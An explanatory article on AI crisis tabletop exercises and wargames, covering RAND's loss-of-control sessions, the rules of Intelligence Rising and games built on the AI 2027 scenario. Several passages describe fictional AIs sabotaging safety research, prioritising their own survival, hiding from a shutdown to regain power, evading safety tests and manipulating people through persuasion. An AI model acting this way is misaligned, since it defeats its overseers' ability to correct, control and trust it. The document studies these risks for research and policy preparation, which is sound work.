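# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises on Losing Control of AI

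## What is an AI crisis exercise?

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which people play the roles of governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems in a fictional emergency involving advanced AI. Researchers began running these exercises around 2017, and officials in several countries have taken part since 2025. Many of the scenarios concern *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Some sessions are *tabletop exercises*, discussions in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond as the crisis unfolds. Others are *wargames*, simulations in which players, usually facing opponents, make decisions that change what happens next. The modern wargame comes from the Prussian army of the 1820s, but businesses, emergency services and aid organisations also use wargames for subjects other than war.

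### A turn, step by step

Twelve people sit around a table playing a US president's senior security advisers, including the secretary of state, the treasury secretary and the country's top general. A briefer tells them that in several cities that morning, driverless cars have crashed, pumps at water plants have stopped and part of the power grid is down. People have died. The attack came through computer networks, and the intelligence agencies cannot tell who launched it. Some analysts suspect a foreign state, while others suspect AI agents that nobody now directs. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The president wants the players' advice within the hour.

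The general proposes a military alert. The treasury secretary asks what happens to payments if the government orders data centres offline. Twenty minutes in, the organisers tell the group in a note that the same failures have begun inside the suspected state. The group argues over whether this means the state is innocent or is hiding its involvement, then recommends both the alert and a shutdown of the worst-hit systems. The person running the session announces that the shutdown has slowed the damage and that the suspected state has responded to the alert by sending out its navy.

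The details are invented, but the situation follows a scenario that the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The example illustrates most of the basic terms. The *facilitator* runs the session, presents the events and often decides what the players' actions achieve. In RAND's version, the facilitator also plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Each participant has a *role*, and RAND asks players to represent the interests of their post without imitating anyone who has held it. A *turn* is one cycle of briefing, decision and result, and represents a set period of fictional time. An *inject* is new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play, such as the note about the second country.

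The facilitator's announcement at the end is *adjudication*, the step that settles what the players' actions achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists four ways to do it. In free adjudication, umpires rely on their own judgement and experience. Rigid adjudication applies fixed rules and data, while semi-rigid adjudication also lets an umpire overrule the result. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on a result. The handbook also warns that umpires can become a "dominant player". This is a serious risk in an AI crisis exercise because whether a shutdown slows a runaway AI is a technical question with no settled answer. A facilitator who rules on it freely brings a personal theory of AI into the game, and everything the players decide afterwards depends on that theory.

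After the last turn, the players step out of their roles and discuss what happened. RAND's facilitators ask them to reassess their first decisions given what they learned later, and sometimes to work out what a government could have done before the crisis. Note-takers record the whole session, and the organisers use the notes to write an *after-action report*, which describes what happened and gives their conclusions. Such reports often recommend *playbooks*, response plans written before a crisis that set out who does what.

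Some organisers appoint an *AI player*, who is always a person, to play the uncontrolled AI. In RAND's scenario nobody plays it, and the AI agents never communicate with the humans. A *language-model player* is a language model in a role that a person would normally take.

### From discussion to wargame

Practitioners disagree about what counts as a wargame. The Ministry of Defence requires that players' decisions affect events and that events affect their decisions. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, use the word for any reality-based decision game with at least one human player, including small seminars. Selway (2025), at the UK's defence wargaming school, counts even a plain debate as a wargame in *Different Wargames for Different Purposes*. Practitioners nickname such a debate a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around talking", and the ministry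 distinguishes it from proper games.

The label on an exercise is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to ask whether different choices by the players would have changed the second turn. In RAND's scenario they would not, because the organisers wrote both briefings in advance. The players learn in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, whatever they advised in the first. This makes the exercise a structured discussion, which can draw out what officials would want to know but can't show whether their advice would have worked. The invented turn above is slightly closer to a wargame, because the shutdown and the alert each had an effect.

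*Discussion-based tabletop exercises* take the fewest resources to run. One open-source example, HAIWIRE, needs little more than a set of prompts. Players draw a random AI incident, then a series of random injects, and say how they would respond to each.

*Free-form role-play* gives players far more freedom. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early AI games in which participants chose their own roles, from presidents to heads of companies and campaign groups, and could attempt anything they could think of. Each turn stood for one or two years. Players negotiated, took private and then public actions, and heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in the year 2035, with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and press reports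 that somebody had built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Sources in the story were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that the system was safe. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. They tried to correct for this by following AI research closely and asking players, after each game, to record where they disagreed with a ruling.

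*Matrix games* make some of that judgement visible, because everyone at the table hears the arguments before the umpire decides. A player proposes an action and gives several specific reasons why it would succeed, the other players may argue against it, and the umpire rules after a short discussion. A player who wants the data centres offline might argue that the sites are few, that their owners fear lawsuits and that engineers are already on hand. An opponent might reply that nobody can tell which machines the agents have reached. A successful action becomes part of the story, and the next player builds on it, as Domaingue explains in *Use Matrix Games in Training*. The weakness is that a persuasive player may win points that an expert outside the room would not concede.

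*Full-scale wargames* have opposing teams, which often work in separate rooms with only partial information about each other, and a control staff of anywhere from one person to hundreds. Rules, data and sometimes computer models determine much of what happens. Selway points out that rigid rules need more data, because a designer who constrains the players must be confident that they understand the subject. Designers of loss-of-control games have little data, which is probably one reason so many AI exercises have loose rules.

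| Format | Length | What settles the result | Cost and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-based tabletop exercise | About twenty minutes for a short HAIWIRE game, two hours for RAND's, a full day for some others | Often nothing; otherwise the facilitator's judgement | Low. RAND's ten to sixteen players need no preparation |
| Free-form role-play | Four to eight turns in the games of Avin and colleagues | The facilitator, sometimes with a random number generator | Low in materials, high in the facilitator's knowledge; some players had a 15- to 30-minute briefing each |
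| Matrix game | Two to three hours, according to Domaingue | Argument, then the umpire's ruling | Low, but it needs an experienced umpire |
| Full-scale wargame | Up to several days | Rules, data and models, often with an umpire who can overrule them | High: designers, analysts, control staff and much of the players' time |

Expensive games are not reliably more useful than cheap ones. The Ministry of Defence cites American experience to support running small, cheap games often, because designers can use what they learn from each game to improve the next.

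### What an exercise is for

An organiser has to decide what the exercise is for before choosing a format. Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in policy games at RAND, distinguishes four purposes. Hogan and Brennen reduce her scheme to two questions: whether the sponsor wants to understand a problem or do something about it, and whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage.

When a problem is new, organisers can use a game to explore the system involved. The cyberattack scenario, for example, would show which agencies, companies and foreign governments matter, and what each needs from the others. When the research is more mature, organisers can compare conditions by telling one set of groups that a state launched the attack and another set that an AI did. Everything else stays the same, and the analyst looks for differences in what the groups recommend. Organisers can also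 use a game to find new options, for instance by asking players what they wish the government had built five years earlier. Finally, they can evaluate a plan that has already been drafted, such as a playbook for shutting down data centres, by giving players a crisis in which to use it.

An exercise used for comparison needs many groups and a fixed scenario, while one used for exploration can benefit from changing the scenario as the organisers learn. RAND ran its scenario four times, made small changes along the way, and asked which issues the players struggled with, which capabilities they lacked and which playbooks they wanted. These runs were exploration, with some search for new options, and should not be read as a controlled comparison. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis,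 while focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses.

Teaching is a fifth purpose. Writers for the security-law site Lawfare list teaching, exploration and analysis as the three main uses of wargames, and many AI exercises exist at least partly to teach. In an article on military education, Bartels observes that role-play suits experienced people from different fields, who learn from one another and quickly form working relationships. But the instructor cannot check everything players tell each other, and they may leave the game firmly believing something false. Bartels therefore recommends follow-up sessions to correct mistakes, especially for beginners.

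Teaching and research can also conflict. If a designer writes the rules to teach players how dangerous haste can be, a disastrous ending is weak evidence that haste is dangerous. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to choose one main aim, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to gather information for them. Avin and colleagues designed their game both to train professionals and to explore possible futures.

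### Loss of control, misuse and racing

Loss of control is one of three dangers that AI exercises tend to mix. It often involves *misaligned AI*, an AI system whose aims differ from those its developers or users intended, but the definition does not require a hostile motive or even a known one. In RAND's scenario, the agents spread through the world's computer networks and take over factories, and nobody knows why. The definition also does not require AGI, and Smith and colleagues note that the meaning of that term is disputed.

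*Misuse* means that people use an AI system to do harm. The system does what they ask, and there is somebody to deter, arrest or bargain with. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten exercises with 119 participants about people who use AI models to create new biological threats. In the exercises' scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic. Humans lose control of the virus, but the AI never acts on its own, so this still counts as misuse.

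In a *race*, states or companies compete to build advanced AI first, and each has a reason to cut corners on safety because it fears a rival will get there sooner. A race can end badly even if no AI system disobeys anyone, because the rivals can go to war over it. Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between the United States, China and their leading AI companies, starts from this problem.

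Designers have good reasons to combine the three. A race can push a company to release a system it does not understand, which may then escape control. Smith and colleagues designed one scenario to cover both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, because a rogue AI would at first have to act through computer networks, much as a human attacker does. Officials in a real emergency also might not know which danger they faced.

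However, the mixture makes results harder to interpret. RAND's players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and call for an assertive response, whereas a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. If a group spends its first turn arguing about whether China is to blame, that turn shows how the group handles uncertainty about the culprit, but not how it would handle an AI it knew to be uncontrolled. Only turns in which the players know the culprit can test that.

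### A short chronology

The first AI strategy role-plays date from around 2017, and by early 2020 Avin and colleagues had held more than thirty events for groups of three to seventy people. Intelligence Rising grew out of this work. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) traces it to a survey of foresight methods that found an unmet need for realistic role-play about AI. In 2024 Hogan and Brennen published software that let language models play tabletop exercises, and tried it on HAIWIRE. Government involvement grew in 2025. That spring Canada's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise for people from government, academia and business, which became the basis of CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. RAND also began its loss-of-control sessions with current and former US officials that spring, and published accounts of its exercises in October.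 *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) came first and covers a scenario named Two Moonshots; an account by Smith and colleagues followed eight days later. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members.

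## How does the game Intelligence Rising work?

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about a race to build advanced AI. Small teams play governments and technology companies over roughly a decade of fictional time, and a facilitator uses dice to help decide what their actions achieve. Nobody plays the AI, and a dice roll at the end determines whether the players lose control of it. Nearly all the rules concern what people do before that roll.

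Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), who designed the game, give the most detailed account of it in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, which draws lessons from 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The rules below date from that period unless another year is given. The British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) describes a documentary of the same name, which follows a wargame by the technology founder Marc Warner. The designers do not list him among their contributors.

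### From free role-play to fixed rules

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. There he took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI, apparently with the institute's Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's own history of the game, the role-play "did not end well". Avin later developed the exercise with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who now teaches at Wichita State University. The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, paid for some of the work.

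The game stayed free-form for two years, and Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across games with so little in common. In September 2019, a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day workshop and produced the first structured version, which had eight roles. The United States had a president and a secretary of defense, China had a president and a defense minister, and Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research.

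A second workshop followed in February 2020, just before the pandemic stopped people from meeting. By April the designers were testing an online version, which ran mainly on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. They simplified the technology rules and added formal conditions for winning and losing. Players began to meet in person again in 2022 but still viewed the game materials on laptops or phones. In 2023 the designers added a *policy tree*, based on the growing research into how governments could regulate the most capable AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyze only games played without the policy tree.

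Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, now runs the game. CSER lists five versions, including a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups. The board game takes four to five hours, or about three in abbreviated form, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts at a shorter version had not worked, and that online players tend to lose interest or answer emails.

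### Teams, powers and secrets

The standard game has four teams: the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Some groups have used Microsoft or Baidu instead, and in March 2025 Axios gave OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of the companies. Two or three people usually share a team. While the game was still free-form, the designers tried many other roles, but found that players without their own AI research, or legal authority over someone else's, could do little to change the result. Leaving these roles out keeps the game manageable but makes it somewhat less realistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small start-ups have produced much of the most innovative AI, while in their game start-ups appear only as surprises that the facilitator introduces.

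Each team has a score for four resources:

- *Hard power* is military force.
- *Soft power* covers persuasion, lawmaking and the ability to attract people.
- *Cyber power* serves for hacking other teams and for defence against them.
- *Budget* pays for staff and for increases in the other powers.

Teams also have a supply of *AI talent*, which represents researchers, data and computing power together. At one participant's request, the designers built a separate mechanism for computing power.

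Each turn represents two years, during which a team may take two policy actions. Its members describe these in their own words. They can propose a treaty, blockade a port, bribe a rival's engineers or do anything else the facilitator accepts. A US team that uses one action on unemployment and the other on winning the next election has none left for AI safety until the next turn. According to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one of the two actions must be public. The facilitator resolves a secret action privately with the team that took it.

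Research works differently, because each team must assign all of its AI talent every turn, either to basic research or to products and other applications. It can keep this work secret too. A company that wants to slow down therefore has to move its researchers to safety research or product development, and trust that its rivals are doing the same. Teams may negotiate first, but they commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together.

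### The technology tree

The *technology tree* is a chart of possible advances in AI, in which later technologies become available only after earlier ones. The online version has two lanes, each with a series of levels. One lane covers AI that understands language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments.

Each advance unlocks further cards. In a sample from the players' slides, a team that develops a General Language Model publishes a paper and gains one point of talent. It can then build the product Prompt Continuation, worth one point of budget, or the capability Automated Propaganda, worth one point of soft power. Because successful research brings in talent, which makes the next success more likely, the rules create an accelerating race that favors the leader.

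Level four contains two systems, and the first team to complete either one safely can win the game. The first is AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals of its own accord. The second is *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of a large collection of specialised AI services that together do what an AGI could. The designers call both "radically transformative AI" and expect either to change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

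Applications of AI also produce *concerns*, which are harmful side effects such as disinformation or lost jobs. Players can spend actions to reduce a concern; otherwise it lowers *global stability*, a score that starts at seven out of ten. Hostile acts between the United States and China also lower the score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the cycle so that companies would get ahead of any government that failed to act early, so the rules are partly why governments fall behind in play.

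The designers also set the pace of technology in the game. In 2019 they made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, to surprise players and to reach transformative AI while world politics still looked familiar. Five years later they judged that this faster pace had been more accurate than their forecasts.

### One turn, with dice

The following turn is invented, but it follows the published rules. The facilitator opens the third turn by announcing that American unemployment is rising and that Alphabet has just released a popular writing assistant. The teams have about half an hour. The US players ask Alphabet to share its safety research, and Alphabet wants lighter regulation in return. The Chinese and Tencent players leave to talk in another room.

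Each team then records its moves. The United States uses soft power to publicly propose a law on testing AI systems before release, and secretly tries to hack Tencent to find out what it is researching. China publicly funds university places in AI and secretly tries to steal research from Alphabet. Alphabet opens a research office abroad, strengthens its cyber defences, and assigns three talent points to the next level of the language lane. Tencent puts its talent into products and uses both actions on recruitment.

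The facilitator now rolls several six-sided dice for each uncertain action, and every 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the 2020 version, a research project received one die for each point of talent, so Alphabet's project has three. The facilitator rolls 2, 5 and 3, which is one success. Whether this is enough depends on how many successes the project needs, and the slides give no number. The odds change greatly with the answer:

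| Dice | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |

In this example the facilitator accepts one success, and Alphabet gains the new technology. The American hack fails, and the facilitator must decide without the dice whether Tencent noticed the attack, whether it can prove who was responsible, and whether the story reaches the press.

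Sometimes the facilitator also decides whether an action needs extra rolls. If the US government tries to nationalise a company, it may have to overcome opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, while nationalisation in China meets less resistance. This is a reasonable view of the two political systems, but it gives the Chinese team an advantage that comes from the designers' judgement rather than the players' actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed in how they handled nationalisation.

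After the rolls, the facilitator updates the scores and tells the players what they would know about the past two years. In the invented turn, no government has addressed the writing assistant's effect on jobs, so global stability drops from six to five. Every second turn also includes a US election. A die roll decides it, and the facilitator takes account of factors such as unemployment or foreign interference. If the other party wins, the US government's players have to change their politics and may abandon what they agreed two years earlier.

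Treaties can also require a *defection check*, in which the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is easier if the players put little work into inspections when they drafted the treaty, so the quality of the agreement matters.

### Winning, losing and the safety roll

A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. It also wins if it leads the next-highest team by three points in one of the four resources and keeps that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures.

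The second way to win lets a government ignore AI research and collect cyber power. Its rivals then have two years to catch up, and they may decide that an unsafe bet on AGI is better than certain defeat. The game has no shared victory for teams that cooperate, although a group can decide that it wants a peaceful world.

When a team is ready to deploy its final system, the facilitator usually asks whether it wants to wait because of safety concerns. If the team goes ahead, a roll determines whether the system is safe. Players improve their odds by completing safety research earlier in the game, but no published table converts that research into a probability, and facilitators have varied in how they judge its effect. Even if the great powers agree to go slowly and nobody cheats, there is typically still a roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use this roll to represent how hard it is to govern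 the technology and to make it safe.

Several teams often reach the final level in the same turn. Each of them then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending for everyone. The arithmetic is harsh. As an illustration, with a probability chosen only for convenience, suppose that each of three systems is safe with probability 0.7. The chance that all three are safe is

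0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about one in three. If only one team deployed, the chance would be 0.7. Three careful teams whose systems are each safe with probability 0.9 have a joint chance of 0.729, barely better than one much less careful team on its own.

The rule also weakens the reward for caution. A lone developer who raises the safety of its system from 0.7 to 1 improves the world's chances by 30 percentage points. If two rivals also deploy systems rated 0.7, the same effort raises the joint chance from 0.343 to 0.49, about half as much. A team that cares only about the outcome would do better to persuade the other two to stop.

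Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the systems fail independently, but real systems might not. If all three companies used the same safety method, or if two of them had stolen the third one's model, one hidden flaw could make all three systems unsafe. In the extreme case, the systems would be either all safe or all unsafe, and the chance that all three are safe would be 0.7. That chance could also be lower than 0.343, for example if the companies competed for the same few safety researchers, so that making one system safer left another less safe. With a probability of 0.7 for each system, the joint chance can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how the failures are related.

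The game also assumes that a safe AI cannot protect the world from an unsafe one. Some people expect the first safe system to be able to do this and others doubt it, but the dice rules exclude the possibility from the start. That may be a sensible choice for a game that aims to teach people about racing. However, it means that a bad ending after three rolls is not evidence that several advanced AI systems would be more dangerous than one.

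### An early online game

Five participants in the fifth AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers, played the game online on a Saturday. Gruetzemacher and three of the players published accounts of it. The date was probably 27 February 2021, for which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a remote game for a training group.

The man playing China was the only experienced player. He expected the others to be cooperative because they worried about AI, and he planned to take advantage of this. China started with five points of cyber power against America's four. From the first turn he invested heavily in secret actions to widen the gap, because a lead of three points would win him the game. His dice rolls failed in the first two turns, but Gruetzemacher, as facilitator, ruled that such large investments still brought lasting benefits.

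Meanwhile, the two US players spent six fictional years negotiating a treaty. All four teams eventually agreed to stop most research into more capable AI and to make safety research public. The treaty had no arbiter and didn't cover companies that nobody was playing, which the facilitator kept advancing. At one point the Chinese player posted a new draft without a clause that would have banned Chinese hacking and lost him a point of cyber power. The Americans were short of time and signed it without noticing the omission.

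When China came close to winning through cyber power, the United States let Alphabet break the treaty. Accounts differ on what the two teams had agreed. According to one US player, they had agreed only to overlook work on cyber weapons, but Alphabet pursued the last technology before AGI. The Alphabet player reasoned that his company had done the most safety research and that somebody else might get there first. He wanted to do the work in secret, but did not understand how secret actions worked and announced it. The US players had already used both their actions, so they felt unable to stop him.

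China attacked Alphabet with three points of hard power and seven of cyber power. China's player had at first considered only anonymous cyberattacks, but changed his mind after Gruetzemacher told him in private that other countries would condone military force. The attack left Alphabet with one point of talent, and Alphabet failed its roll for AGI. A newly elected US president then launched nuclear weapons at China, but China still won through its cyber power.

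The players learned something about treaties and rogue companies, but the outcome also depended partly on the game's rules and the facilitator. The US player who had let Alphabet go ahead wrote that he regretted it and had been unnerved by how easily he gave up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. He wished for a version in which everyone could win together. The crisis began when China approached a victory condition that exists only in the game. The limit of two actions then kept the United States from enforcing its own treaty, and a remark by the facilitator helped turn a cyberattack into an invasion. Gruetzemacher also had doubts afterwards, and thought that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its project secret.

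China chose to develop CAIS and to spend years checking it before full deployment. The game ended with a safety roll, in which Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die and the result was that the system was safe. China then used it to establish its rule over the world. The choice to wait is unusual. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later wrote that no team in their 43 games had delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Either they do not count checking planned in advance as a delay, or they overlooked this game.

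## How are published AI scenarios turned into exercises?

In Intelligence Rising, the players' research and the dice determine when advanced AI arrives. Another family of exercises takes its timetable from *AI 2027*, a story released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI. Players decide what they would do as AI improves roughly on that schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote the story with three other researchers, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to make the text more readable.

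### The story and its timetable

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its own AI models to speed up its AI research. China steals one of the models, and the leading Chinese company stays close behind. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work of their newest system, Agent-4, and they find signs that it is quietly sabotaging safety research. The evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must either shelve Agent-4 and perhaps lose the lead, or keep using a system that may be misaligned. The story has one ending in which the race continues and humanity does not survive, and another in which the company slows down and humans stay in control.

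Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote "AI 2027" as a prediction, not as advice. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They wrote the disastrous ending first, then added the second to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises.

About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, along with comments from more than 100 people, according to its authors. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the vaguer but compatible figure of "more than a dozen" exercises, with hundreds of participants, and puts the number of runs so far at over 30. The authors say that running the games forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss advanced AI.

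Later exercises then took their opening situation and pace from the story, so it is hard to treat the games and the story as separate evidence. If a game in 2026 ends much as *AI 2027* does, one reason may be that the players started from its premises, which its authors had already refined by watching similar games.

The standard exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when OpenBrain has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China is running a stolen copy. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last its researchers feel they can predict with any confidence. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, but expect governments to consider extreme measures afterwards.

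From there the pace depends on the *AI R&D progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company with AI help makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, which is about half of all progress in AI; the rest comes from more computing power. In the story it is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 by January 2027. At a multiplier of 3, a turn that represents three months contains nine months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace. Because the multiplier keeps rising, later turns bring more change than earlier ones, but the players still have half an hour to respond.

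In AI 2027, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027. The scenario describes this pace as very uncertain and says progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A government could pass laws, face an election and renegotiate a failed treaty in five years, but it could do almost none of this in ten weeks. A game that uses only the one-year pace doesn't test how players would respond with much less or much more time.

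### An afternoon as the AI

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, published an account of one session in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI Futures Project. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI, which became more capable in every round, including at training its own successors.

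Adler's first task was to roll dice for the AI's values. He explains that he and the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful systems might or might not share human values. The roll went badly for the humans. His AI was not malicious, but he was to put its survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

Intelligence Rising also uses dice to represent this uncertainty, but the roll comes at the end and settles whether the final system is safe. In the *AI 2027* exercise, the roll comes at the start, and the person playing the AI then acts on it. The other players can notice and fight a loss of control by looking for warning signs, testing the AI, bargaining with it or trying to switch it off. The drawback is that the AI's success depends on that person's ingenuity. Adler expected his plans to be worse than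 anything a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would devise.

Adler valued the role because it showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, and he titled his account "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk". This is good evidence that the exercise affected an expert who already worried about the subject, but it provides little evidence about whether the choices he made as the AI resembled those a real one would make.

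### Rulings and results

Other groups also run the exercise. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a three-to-four-hour session in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an undated event page. The players represent the US government, a leading AI company's managers and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, whom the organisers call "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when a result is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months, so eight turns cover at most two years. This version starts in January 2028, nine months later than the original.

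These exercises depend so much on the facilitator that having to make rulings quickly becomes a problem. One participant in a session of more than six hours wanted accurate responses to the players' inventive strategies instead of quick rulings from a facilitator short of time.

Sometimes the players decide how the exercise ends. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player recalls a session in Washington in which the AI openly turned against the humans. The players agreed to shut it down worldwide and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that the humans had lost because the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to regain power, but they didn't play out its return. The session gives a good reason to prepare a fast shutdown in advance, although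 the defeat depended on what the players believed a superintelligence could do with a handful of machines.

The AI Futures Project has published only a loose summary of its results. Most games end with somebody developing superintelligence, which is sometimes misaligned and sometimes does what people intended. Some governments react so late that they cede power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every game, as one would expect from an opening briefing that includes a stolen AI model. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. The summary gives no counts, so an outsider cannot calculate how often humans kept control, or how much better they did when the dice gave the AI good values.

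### Two cautious governments

One participant played two of these games and compared them. In the first, the US government was far more competent and far more worried about AI than the participant expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities instead. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

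The participant's explanation is that China has much less to bargain with. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. If talks fail, the United States will probably win the race, at some risk that AI takes over. China would lose, so it has reason to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it, because they were afraid of opposing the United States. In "Optimal China", China made the offer, but it had nothing to give an American government that was ahead and unwilling to compromise.

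Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that control of advanced AI is worth 1 to the country that wins the race, and nothing to anyone if the AI takes over. If American leaders expect to win but see a 20 per cent risk of takeover, they value the race at 0.8 and should prefer a safe agreement that gives them a share of 0.9. If they see no risk, they value the race at 1 and would reject any share China could offer. China expects close to nothing from losing, so even a share of 0.1 is an improvement. On these assumptions, China's competence matters less than what American leaders believe about the risk.

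Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more boldly, especially by pressing for a deal early. He agrees that its position was difficult, partly because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, and would like to try the scenario again. His objection is reasonable, since another Chinese player might have found a way to make the race harder for the Americans or to convince them of the danger. The organisers also draw the AI's goals again for each game, so the cautious government was probably not the only difference between the two games, which are too few to separate the causes.

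The AI in "Optimal China" wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed its desire for power because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. The AI gained much of its influence by persuasion. Once AI advisers were good enough, everyone important needed one, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. The participant also thought persuasion could make an obedient AI dangerous, because it could persuade the people who write its rules to change them to match its values.

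The participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the *AI 2027* team only weakly predicted superhuman persuasion, and that the story would not change much without it. A game can depend more on persuasive AI, because players spend most of their time talking and an AI player's easiest move is to offer somebody advice.

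### How many AIs are there?

The same game led to an argument about how many separate AIs an exercise should include. One critic expected thousands or millions of AIs with different goals but equal intelligence. Today's models get many of their goals from the instructions and software around them, so two copies of one model can pursue different goals. On this view, a game with one to four AI factions leaves out most of the conflict that would occur among the AIs.

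A defender of the game replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same instructions and worked towards the company's goals. They made up about 20 per cent of the world's AIs at the start, and at one point slightly more than half. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90 per cent of computing power, money and access to powerful people. The many smaller factions could cause trouble or issue warnings but had little power.

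The participant added that the public could use the most advanced AIs for part of the game, and that this did not change the result, although it might have if the humans had agreed to pause. The reply is convincing if AIs with the same instructions act together. It also depends on the story's pace. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander explains that freely available models are a year or two behind the leading companies' models, and that the jump to superintelligence takes about as long. The public's AIs would then be too weak to act as a check. If progress were five times slower, they would have time to catch up, and the critic's crowded world would be more plausible.

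The game's AIs also fought among themselves when their instructions differed. One of their goals was to follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, which rank principles such as human rights above an operator's instructions. Physical control of the computers and the ability to write those instructions therefore became important during a power struggle inside an American company.

### From prediction to plan

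In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second major scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, and the game with the cautious US government closely resembles it. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the scenario's main measures as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls it a wish list. He also credits *AI 2027* with correctly predicting the rapid spread of AI coding agents in early 2026, though as a contributor he is not a neutral judge.

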